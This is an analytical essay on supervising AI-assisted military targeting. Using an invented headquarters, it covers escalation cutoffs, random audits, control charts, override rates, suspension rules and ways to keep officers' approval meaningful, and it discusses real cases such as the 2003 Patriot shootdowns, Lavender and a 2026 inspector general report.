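A commander can set two cutoffs in advance, one for normal periods and one for busy periods, with a written condition for switching between them, and require the software to log each switch. The fixed triggers should stay the same under both cutoffs. If those triggers alone send the experts more cases than they can handle, the strikes should wait.

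### 108 exceptions a day

The staff of the fictional headquarters apply their rules to the 576 cases that the commander does not decide. They first apply fixed triggers, which send experts every target near a protected site, every case in which two sources disagree, every file with evidence older than the commander's limit and both strikes bound for the higher headquarters. The staff then rank the remaining cases by benefit per minute and send the experts those above the normal cutoff. Low confidence raises p in that ranking but does not send a case to an expert by itself. For example, an analyst who gets a doubtful label in empty desert can ask for another image.

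| Recommendation (all figures invented) | Cases | Fixed trigger | Expected loss | All exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 320 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Sensor moves | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additions to the target list | 82 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Strikes on new targets | 34 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| All | 576 | 64 | 44 | 108 |

None of the sensor moves go to an expert, because the duty officer can usually reverse them and most would miss their ten-minute deadline during the wait. More than three-quarters of the strikes go to an expert, although strikes make up only 6 percent of the cases.

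At six minutes each, the 108 reviews take 648 of the 1,008 minutes the experts can spend on cases. The remaining 360 minutes have to cover everything else they check, including the random audits.

Suppose the number of cases doubles for a day and the mix stays the same. The 216 exceptions would need 1,296 minutes, more than the experts have. The 128 cases from the fixed triggers would take 768 minutes, leaving at most 240 minutes, enough for 40 of the 88 cases from the ranking. The staff switch to the busy cutoff the commander approved beforehand. Of the 48 cases below it, the image labels go ahead without an expert, while the strikes and list additions wait for an expert or lapse.

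## Supervising the unreviewed cases through samples and trends

The fictional headquarters' three experts review the day's 108 exceptions. Analysts, duty officers and the colonel handle the other 468 recommendations under the commander's instructions, without expert review. To find out how good those decisions are, the experts need random audits, reviews of cases drawn by chance from the 468.

Only a random audit can show how many errors the escalation rules miss. Suppose the experts find 12 errors among the 108 exceptions (all figures for this headquarters are invented). They can't tell from that count whether they have caught nearly all of the day's errors or only a few. If audits then show that about 2 percent of the other 468 cases are wrong, those cases contain about 9.4 errors, and the rules are catching about 56 percent of the total (12 of 21.4).

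Experts who pick cases that look odd will mostly pick the kinds of cases the rules already flag, and complaints from units cover only the errors that somebody noticed. A random number generator should draw the cases after the officers have decided them, so that nobody can take special care over the ones an expert will read. The expert should also form a view before seeing the officer's decision.

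Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses combined results over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Random audits are a form of systemic oversight.

### From artillery shells to MIL-STD-105

The surest way to test an artillery shell is to fire it, but that destroys the shell, so inspectors can't test every one this way. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories addressed such problems by developing acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. The U.S. Army used sampling tables to inspect munitions during the Second World War. Such wartime tables led to MIL-STD-105, a military standard that the Defense Department issued in 1950 and cancelled in 1995 in favor of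 a civilian equivalent.

For a batch of 468 items at the normal inspection level, the standard required a sample of 50. If the buyer had set the acceptable quality level at 1.5 percent defective, the inspector accepted the batch if the sample had two or fewer defects and otherwise rejected it. After two rejections in five consecutive batches, the inspector switched to stricter inspection. If quality still did not recover, the inspector stopped accepting batches until the supplier fixed the fault.

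A headquarters usually can't wait for audit results before acting, the way an inspector can keep a batch of shells in the warehouse until the results are in. By the time an expert audits a sensor move or a strike, the drone has moved or the bomb has landed. The target list can be held back, though, because its 30 unescalated additions do not become an order until the night. If the experts audit some in the afternoon and find a serious error, the staff can hold back the rest.

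### Sixty audits a day

The exceptions leave the experts 360 minutes, enough for 60 audits of six minutes each. If 2 percent of the cases are wrong, the chance that the 60 include at least one error is:

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70

That gives a 70 percent chance in a day and a more than 99 percent chance in five days. The exact daily figure is about 72 percent, because 60 is a sizable share of 468. The calculation assumes that the experts recognize every error they see. If they recognize only four in five, the daily chance falls to 62 percent, and they will estimate the error rate at 1.6 percent when it is 2 percent.

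The staff will almost certainly learn within a week that errors are getting through, but the audit stops very few of them. On an average day, it catches about 1.2 of the 9.4 errors and misses the other 8.2, which adds up to about 41 missed errors over the five days.

Sampling measures how well a process works but does not protect the individual case, so it cannot replace prior review of an irreversible act. The colonel or the lieutenant colonel still needs to read the file before approving each of the eight unescalated strikes a day. A later audit may show that the two officers approve bad strikes, which could protect people near future targets but would come too late for people near targets already struck.

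A plain draw also includes only one of the eight strikes on average, and on about a third of days it includes none. The staff could instead draw from each kind of case separately, for example by auditing all eight strikes, 16 list additions, 12 sensor moves and 24 image labels. To estimate the overall error rate, they would then have to weight each kind by its number of cases, because a simple average would give the eight strikes the weight of 62.

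Audits are also the easiest work to drop on a busy day. When the number of cases doubles, exceptions can fill all 1,008 minutes the experts have, leaving no time for audits when hurried people are most likely to make mistakes. The commander could reserve 90 minutes of the experts' time for 15 audits regardless of caseload, but they would then review 15 fewer exceptions.

### What a clean audit proves

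Suppose the experts audit 60 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence range for the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 60 cases the limit is 5 percent, so a day with no errors in the sample is compatible with as many as 23 errors among the 468. Five such days, or 300 cases, lower the limit to 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases without an error, or 50 days.

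The upper limit on the error rate is much looser for strikes because there are fewer of them. Even if the experts audit all eight strikes every day, a week with no errors found covers only 56 strikes, which puts the upper limit at about one in 19. An officer who reports "no errors in this week's strikes" should give the commander that figure too.

The rule holds only if the sample is random, the experts would notice an error, and the process stays the same. After a software update, the count has to restart.

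### Control charts

When the experts do find errors, the staff have to decide whether the number is unusual. Walter Shewhart, also at Bell, devised the control chart for this purpose in 1924. The staff plot the number of errors found each day and investigate when it exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. With a 2 percent baseline and 60 cases, the limit is:

60 × 0.02 + 3 × √(60 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5

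Five errors in a day trigger an alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens on about 0.7 percent of days, or about once every 140 days.

The daily chart is slow to detect a moderate change. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, the audit finds five or more errors on only about 18 percent of days, so the staff wait five or six days on average for an alarm. About 20 errors go unaudited on each of those days.

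Pooling the results of several days helps, as long as the staff choose the limit with some care.

| Rule applied over five days | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more errors on any single day | 3.5% | 63% |
| 14 or more errors in the five-day total | 0.3% | 64% |
| 11 or more errors in the five-day total | 4.1% | 89% |

The middle row shows the total with the usual limit of three standard deviations. It detects the rise no more often than the daily chart but gives far fewer false alarms. The bottom row allows about as many false alarms as the daily chart and detects the rise much more often.

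The staff can avoid waiting for the end of a five-day period by keeping a running score, a method the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each day they add the number of errors found and subtract two, never letting the score fall below zero, and they investigate when it reaches four. Suppose the experts find three errors on Monday, four on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. The score goes from one to three to four, which triggers an alarm on Wednesday even though no single day had five errors. With these settings, a rise to 5 percent triggers an alarm after 4.4 days on average, and false alarms come about once in 190 days, both of which are better than the daily chart.

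A control chart detects change from a baseline, so it depends on an accurate baseline. If the staff measured their 2 percent rate during a bad month, later bad months will look normal on the chart. Unusually good runs are also worth checking. At a true rate of 2 percent, four clean days in a row should happen less than 1 percent of the time, and such a run may mean that tired auditors are missing errors.

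### Patterns by sensor, place and software version

An overall error rate can hide a serious fault in one part of the work. Suppose a camera with a damaged lens supplies 5 percent of the cases, and 20 percent of those cases are wrong. The overall rate rises only from 2 percent to 2.9 percent, and the charts would probably take weeks to show the change. Counting errors by camera makes the fault obvious, because in 20 days the audits cover about 60 of that camera's cases, and the experts find about 12 errors where they would normally find one.

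The staff should count errors by sensor, place, case type, software version and reviewer, because each may require a different remedy. A cluster in one district may come from an old map. If errors rise in every district on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause, and the staff can compare cases from before and after it. Differences between reviewers are the hardest to interpret, since the most experienced analyst often gets the most difficult images. To compare reviewers fairly, the staff must assign cases at random or have two reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers.

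A staff that examines enough groups will also find some with unusually many errors just by chance. If they examine 50 groups of 60 cases each, and the true error rate is 2 percent in all of them, one or two groups will still show four or more errors. The experts should audit a fresh sample from the same group before blaming a camera or an analyst. A damaged lens will keep producing errors in the new sample, but a cluster that arose by chance will usually not recur.

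### Override rates

The software already records how often people reject or change its recommendations. This override rate is cheap to collect but easy to misread.

A very low refusal rate may mean the recommendations are good, or that people approve them without reading. Audits help tell these apart. Suppose the two officers who hold the delegated authority approve all 960 strikes recommended to them in 30 days, while audits suggest that 2 percent of such recommendations are wrong. The officers should have refused about 19, so they are probably not checking. If audits had found almost no errors, the same record would be much less worrying.

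A very high rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The software may be poor, officers may distrust it without good reason, or they may have information it lacks, such as a river crossing planned for the morning. If experts audit the rejected recommendations and agree with most of the rejections, the software needs to be fixed or withdrawn. If they disagree with most, the officers need training or a better explanation of how the software works.

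Even a moderate rate can conceal very different performance. Take two officers who each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| Result (all figures invented) | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 2 | 18 |

Both officers override 2 percent of recommendations, which is also the share that is wrong, but officer B approves nine times as many wrong ones. A commander who set 2 percent as a target would be satisfied with both, so override rates work better as a prompt for questions. For example, if the rate drops from 6 percent to 1 percent in a month and the audited quality of the recommendations hasn't changed, the officers may have stopped checking them. Planted test cases can measure more directly whether officers are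 still checking.

### When to suspend a delegation

The general's order for Zone 4 already lists events that suspend the colonel's authority, such as a software change. Some audit results should suspend it too, and the general should write down which ones in advance, because after a worrying result the people who want to keep striking will have reasons to explain it away.

A single serious error can be enough to justify a suspension. But a rise in minor errors may be a false alarm, and a suspension has its own drawbacks, such as launchers that escape, so it makes sense to check a statistical alarm before stopping anything.

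| Result (invented thresholds) | Response |
|---|---|
| An audited strike fell outside the written limits or hit a protected site | Suspend that authority at once |
| The running score reaches four | Spend the next day's audits on the group with the most errors |
| Five or more errors in 60 fresh cases from one sensor or software version | Stop using that sensor or version for delegated decisions |
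| No audits for two days | Suspend delegated strikes until audits resume |

The last row matters because otherwise a headquarters could avoid every suspension by not looking.

The staff also have to be able to carry out the response. If the general suspends delegation for the eight unescalated strikes and sends them to an expert first, the reviews take 48 minutes a day, which the experts can free up by doing eight fewer audits. Reviewing the 290 unescalated image labels would take 1,740 minutes, far more than the experts have. For labels, the staff need another fallback, such as returning to the previous software version or requiring a second sensor.

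An officer outside the operations section should be able to impose a suspension, and only the commander should lift it. Allowing up to four errors in 150 fresh cases is a more sensible test for lifting it than requiring none. Software that has returned to its normal 2 percent error rate would pass about 82 percent of the time, and software still at 5 percent would pass about 13 percent of the time. Zero errors in 150 cases would show, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below 2 percent, but software back at 2 percent would fail that test 95 percent of the time.

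### Strikes whose results nobody knows

An expert who audits a strike file can judge whether the officer reasoned well from the evidence in it. That judgment doesn't show whether the truck really was a launcher, and the evidence needed to establish that is often late and incomplete.

Three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 are an example. The official count of civilian casualties reached Congress 16 months later, in August 2026, in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). The department reported 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that another 18 incidents were still under investigation. The count also leaves out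 deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from the same campaign in Yemen. Airwars collects reported deaths, while the department lists those it acknowledges, so the gap does not prove that either count is wrong. But a staff that judged its targeting by the official number alone would be using a figure that was late and probably too low.

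Even less evidence is available for Iran. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). He knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. This does not show that the error rate is very low. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.02 percent if somebody had checked the result of every munition and found no error, but a command that cannot corroborate reports has not checked every result.

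The United States has also not published any findings from its investigation of the Minab school strike. The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft defense bill, like the House committee's, seeks to force the release of the Minab report, and that it also covers other civilian-harm investigations. Units may be receiving the lessons privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

A headquarters can report its error rate as a range that accounts for the strikes it could not check. Suppose the staff follow up 100 strikes and can establish the result of 60, of which three hit the wrong target. The error rate for all 100 is then between 3 percent, if the other 40 all hit the right target, and 43 percent, if they all hit the wrong one. A staff that reports only the 3 percent is assuming that every unknown strike was sound. The 5 percent rate among the known strikes isn't a safe estimate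 either, because results are hardest to establish in ruined cities, where mistakes may be more common.

The staff can narrow the range by collecting new imagery of randomly chosen struck sites a week later, and by accepting reports from outside groups. If the decision record includes the software version, the staff can still trace a finding that arrives a year late to the right cause.

### The inspector general's report of May 2026

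The Pentagon once planned to collect this information centrally. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of fiscal 2025. One action was to create a shared data platform for reports and investigations of civilian harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated May 13, 2026.

The inspector general found that the department had made real progress by February 2025, having issued a policy, hired staff and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The report's main text rates seven of the 11 objectives as mostly complete at that point and four as partially complete, while an appendix lists six and five. But by the end of fiscal 2025, the department had not fully implemented any of them. The inspector general blames slow hiring, actions that had to wait for other actions,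 and weak direction from the steering committee, which did not assign responsible offices until December 2024.

In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it heavily. Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They stopped funding the data platform and holding committee meetings, and they lost or reassigned many of the staff.

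The platform may already have had problems. The report's summary describes it as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to the appendix, user testing had shown that it was still unusable. The inspector general also found that there were no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a common list of questions, so even with a working platform, figures from different commands might not have been comparable.

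The steering committee had a supervision problem much like the fictional headquarters'. It tracked the plan with a tool in which offices reported their own progress, and an official in the policy office admitted that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports and had required supporting documents. The inspector general could not verify the Joint Staff's claim because the policy office denied access to the tool.

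The report concludes that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. It recommends a plan to ensure compliance, and sample guidance and training for the commands. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby partially agreed but saw no need for the plan. He argued that the department already complied because it had named the responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. He expected a review of the policy by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff also partially agreed. It asked the inspector general to delete several findings and objected to speeding up the guidance because that could lower its quality. The inspector general lists both recommendations as unresolved.

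The inspector general has the stronger argument. The law requires the named official to oversee compliance with the policy, so naming someone meets only part of the requirement. Colby is right that an unfinished action plan does not by itself break the law, but the inspector general wrote only that the department "may not comply."

Others think the report was too mild. A former head of harm assessments at the center called it a "whitewash." In Just Security, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, says that many of the findings match its own research but questions the inspector general's political independence. The gaps predate 2025. In 2021, the inspector general's office found that Central Command's casualty reviews might contain errors and omissions.

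The center has meanwhile been developing software for part of the work. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The report also credits a prototype AI assistant with cutting the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The article gives no error rate for the assistant. To get a first estimate, trained analysts could redo 60 randomly chosen assessments from the original evidence.

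## Making sure that human approval involves real judgment

In the fictional headquarters, two officers decide 32 strikes a day under delegated authority. Random audits happen only after a strike, so for most people near a target the officer's review is the last protection. That review takes a few minutes, and it protects them only if the officer would reject a wrong recommendation.

### What an officer needs in order to refuse

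An officer's approval involves real judgment only if the officer has time to read the file, evidence from outside the system that made the recommendation, enough competence to question the recommendation, the power to refuse it, and confidence that refusing will bring no penalty.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow in September 1983, had most of these. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and he had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radar, a separate source of evidence, showed nothing. He knew that the satellite system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm. By his own account, his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

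Independent evidence is the hardest requirement to check, because sources can agree without being independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect the enemy, in which case the three reports provided less evidence than they seemed to. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make the lethal decision.

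Refusing a strike is also riskier for an officer's career than approving one. If an officer refuses to strike a launcher and it then fires on the port, everyone will know who let it go, whereas a mistaken strike on a water tanker may go undiscovered for months. A commander can partly correct this by having experts audit refusals as well as approvals, and by promising in writing that a well-reasoned refusal will not count against an officer even if it turns out to be wrong.

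### West Point cadets and the public

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is when people reject a machine's sound advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both among 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. In May 2025, each cadet judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right.

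Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and people with more knowledge were better calibrated. Only 25 respondents passed the short quiz on AI, so the results are weak evidence about real experts. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 respondents who had attended university and were no older than 25.

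When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and young members of the public 18.2 percent. The margins of uncertainty, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap. Cadets also sensibly took testing into account, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

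Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure looks unreliable. For the cadets it is 229 of 516 rounds, and 516 is roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI recommendation. The 229 rounds therefore probably include many in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The difference in following wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets in 2025 and students in other countries in 2022. They suggest that military education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

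The cadets were also not yet officers, and their mistakes could not have killed anyone. They judged ten aircraft, whereas a duty officer may be on the fortieth file of a long shift. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while the software in the fictional headquarters is wrong about 2 percent of the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate, so a good system could produce more of these errors than the experiment did. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

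### Following wrong answers against the clock

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people in all. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the tempting answer with a confident explanation on some puzzles, chosen at random.

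In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71 percent right when it was accurate and 32 percent when it was not. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed it 80 percent of the time. But people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone, and the 14-point fall in accuracy, from 46 to 32 percent, is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half its answers were wrong.

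The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for those with no limit. This comparison shows no increase in deference, although Gupta writes that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI. The limit did reduce accuracy, from 52 to 39 percent across the puzzles with a chatbot available, partly because the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

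Extra time may therefore not be enough to make officers at a headquarters question a recommendation. Motivation and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they were correct. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. The researchers combined the payment with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more.

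None of the three experiments tested a trained staff. An officer has professional knowledge, colleagues to ask and a much stronger incentive than 20 cents to get the answer right. But the officer may be exhausted and under fire, and will rarely learn the same day whether an approval was correct. Some of these differences would improve judgment and others would impair it, so neither the 72 percent from Wharton nor the 8 percent from West Point is a sound estimate for a targeting cell.

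### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado that matched overly broad criteria for an anti-radar missile. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their drills had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little outside information to check against. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

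Ten days later, on April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken his jet for a ballistic missile.

In findings published in 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriots had performed well against Iraqi missiles. It attributed the shootdowns to identification equipment that worked badly, poor links between the batteries and the rest of the air defense network, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired few missiles, so even if the system very rarely misclassified aircraft, it was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

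The Tornado's case shows that the power to refuse can achieve little on its own. The Patriot crew that shot it down could have held fire, but they had about a minute, no second source of data on the airspace and training that discouraged doubt. They would have had no more time against a real missile, and a crew that hesitates over every contact will eventually let one through. Giving operators more control therefore helps only if they also have better evidence.

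Crews can also be wrong to distrust a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion and write that the ship's system identified the aircraft as an airliner. This overstates what the system got right, which was that the aircraft was climbing.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known allegation of empty approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

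By this account, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence after staff checked several hundred of the names and found that about 90 percent were right. That would be a serious misuse of sampling. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and officers could not tell from the sample which ones. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these mistakes.

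The Israeli military denied the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the account of strike decisions made in seconds was probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If commanders knowingly accepted a one-in-ten error rate, the junior officers were following a policy, and automation bias does not explain their decisions. More of the responsibility would then fall on the commanders, but this would offer little reassurance about the targets.

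The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they say people did. An outside inquiry could test both accounts with logs showing when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and how many names they rejected. No such logs are public, so the 20-second figure remains a serious allegation from several insiders, not an established average.

### Choices made before the commander looks

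An officer can review every recommendation carefully and still have little control, because the software and the people who configured it determine what the officer will see. ABC 17 News describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how Maven identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Someone has to set the confidence level at which an object enters that workflow, the filters that remove options, and the order in which the remaining options appear.

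The order in which options are listed can by itself settle a decision. For example, the software might rank the three options for the truck beside the school by their chance of success in percent, minus a penalty for each expected civilian injury.

| Option (all figures invented) | Penalty of 5 per injury | Penalty of 10 per injury | Penalty of 20 per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now (90% success, 4 injuries) | **70** | 50 | 10 |
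| Small bomb now (70% success, 1 injury) | 65 | **60** | 50 |
| Large bomb after three o'clock (54% success, almost no injuries) | 54 | 54 | **54** |

Each option ranks first under one of the three penalties, so whoever sets the penalty is making a command judgment, as is whoever sets the losses in an escalation rule.

People tend to accept the top option. In a 2007 experiment, Bing Pan and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 students using Google and secretly reversed the order of some results. The students still favored the links near the top, even when these were less relevant. The study was small and the task was low-stakes, but a hurried officer has more reason than a student to stop at the first acceptable choice.

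Options that the AI leaves out are harder to deal with, because nobody is asked to approve the omission. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid.

A headquarters can show the options unranked, or in an order that changes from case to case, and always include waiting and doing nothing as options. If it needs a ranking, the commander should set the penalty, and the screen should show whether a different penalty would change which option ranks first. An expert should regularly review a random sample of what the filters removed.

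### A cap on cases per hour

The simplest way to protect an officer's time is to limit how many cases the officer may approve in an hour. At 70 percent utilisation, an officer has 42 minutes of each hour for review, enough for four strikes at ten minutes each. The two officers in the fictional headquarters average 1.3 strikes an hour, and if these arrive at random, more than four will arrive in the same hour once every three or four days. If the number of strikes doubled, this would happen about three times a day.

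The fifth case should then go to another qualified officer, wait, or lapse. If the software approved it by default, the cap would make matters worse.

No published experiment appears to have tested such a cap in targeting. The studies of missile and drone operators support keeping workloads moderate, but the Wharton result suggests that people with plenty of time will still follow bad advice. A cap prevents a headquarters from spending only 20 seconds on each target, but it does not ensure that officers use the extra time to examine the file carefully.

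### A first judgment before the machine's

A headquarters could also hide the AI's recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional answer. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this with 130 people in Britain and two well-known puzzles. Participants without AI got 33 percent right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49 percent, and those who could answer first and then consult it got 67 percent.

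ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct. People who could answer first sent it an average of 1.3 prompts each, compared with 0.6 for the others, so they may have done better because they took more good advice. The experiment doesn't show whether answering first helps people resist bad advice, which is what matters for a strike. If answering first mainly makes people consult the machine more, it could do harm when the machine is wrong.

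Zana Buçinca and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. In 2021, they asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least. Officers will probably dislike these designs too and look for ways around them.

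Suppose a first judgment adds two minutes to each strike review in the fictional headquarters. Sixteen reviews then take 192 minutes of a 12-hour shift, or 27 percent, which the officers have time for. The officer must also start from unmarked evidence, because an image with a yellow box around the truck and the file name "launcher" would reveal the machine's answer before the officer gives one.

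### A stated reason for approval

Requiring officers to explain an approval gives investigators a record but may not improve the decision. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability helps under fairly narrow conditions. People think more critically if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they have already decided, or know what the audience wants to hear, they mostly defend the answer they have.

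Officers fill in a "reason for approval" box after they have decided, usually for a commander who wants launchers destroyed, and a language model can write a convincing entry. A more useful form would ask which fact the officer checked outside the target file and what finding would have led to a refusal. An auditor can verify the first answer, and an officer who can't answer the second question was probably not going to refuse. Officers should know from the start of a shift that someone outside the operations section will question them about a few of these answers.

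### Planted wrong recommendations

Planting errors is the only one of the five remedies that directly measures whether an officer would refuse a bad recommendation. Someone outside the operations section builds a realistic file with a known fault, such as a damage estimate that assumes a school is empty on a day when classes are in session, and adds it to the officer's queue. The officer doesn't know which files are tests.

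Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage and tell the screener afterwards, partly because people miss rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In later work, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. Planted errors could work the same way, because they make faults less rare and provide feedback that real strikes seldom do.

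Evidence from automated systems is more mixed. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people operate a simulated life-support plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose the fictional headquarters plants one faulty strike file per officer per day. After 30 days, the commander looks into any officer who has caught fewer than 22 of the 30. An officer who reliably catches 90 percent would catch fewer than 22 only about 0.2 percent of the time, while one who catches half would catch 22 or more less than 1 percent of the time. If each file takes an expert 20 minutes to build, the two files needed each day take as much expert time as about seven random audits.

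Tests with planted files need strict safeguards. The software must block a planted file from reaching an aircrew, even if the officer approves it, and no one should send a real drone to investigate a fake truck. The officer should learn the result at once. The commander should respond to a first failure with training rather than punishment, or officers will start refusing sound strikes to protect themselves.

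An officer might also suspect that a strange real case is only a test and approve it carelessly, so every case needs the same treatment. Planted errors test an officer's judgment only if the officer has some way to find them. If every available source repeats the same outdated record, a failure reflects the evidence more than the officer's judgment.

### A second AI that argues against the first

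In War on the Rocks, Summers proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could also find relevant precedents and warn when a strike would trouble a coalition partner. He expects commanders to want this because their careers and possibly their liberty depend on avoiding a serious mistake.

Some experiments support the use of AI critics, though none involved targeting. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they saw no arguments. The models could quote the story, and the system checked the quotations against the text, so the judges could rely on them. The same year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained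 a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist.

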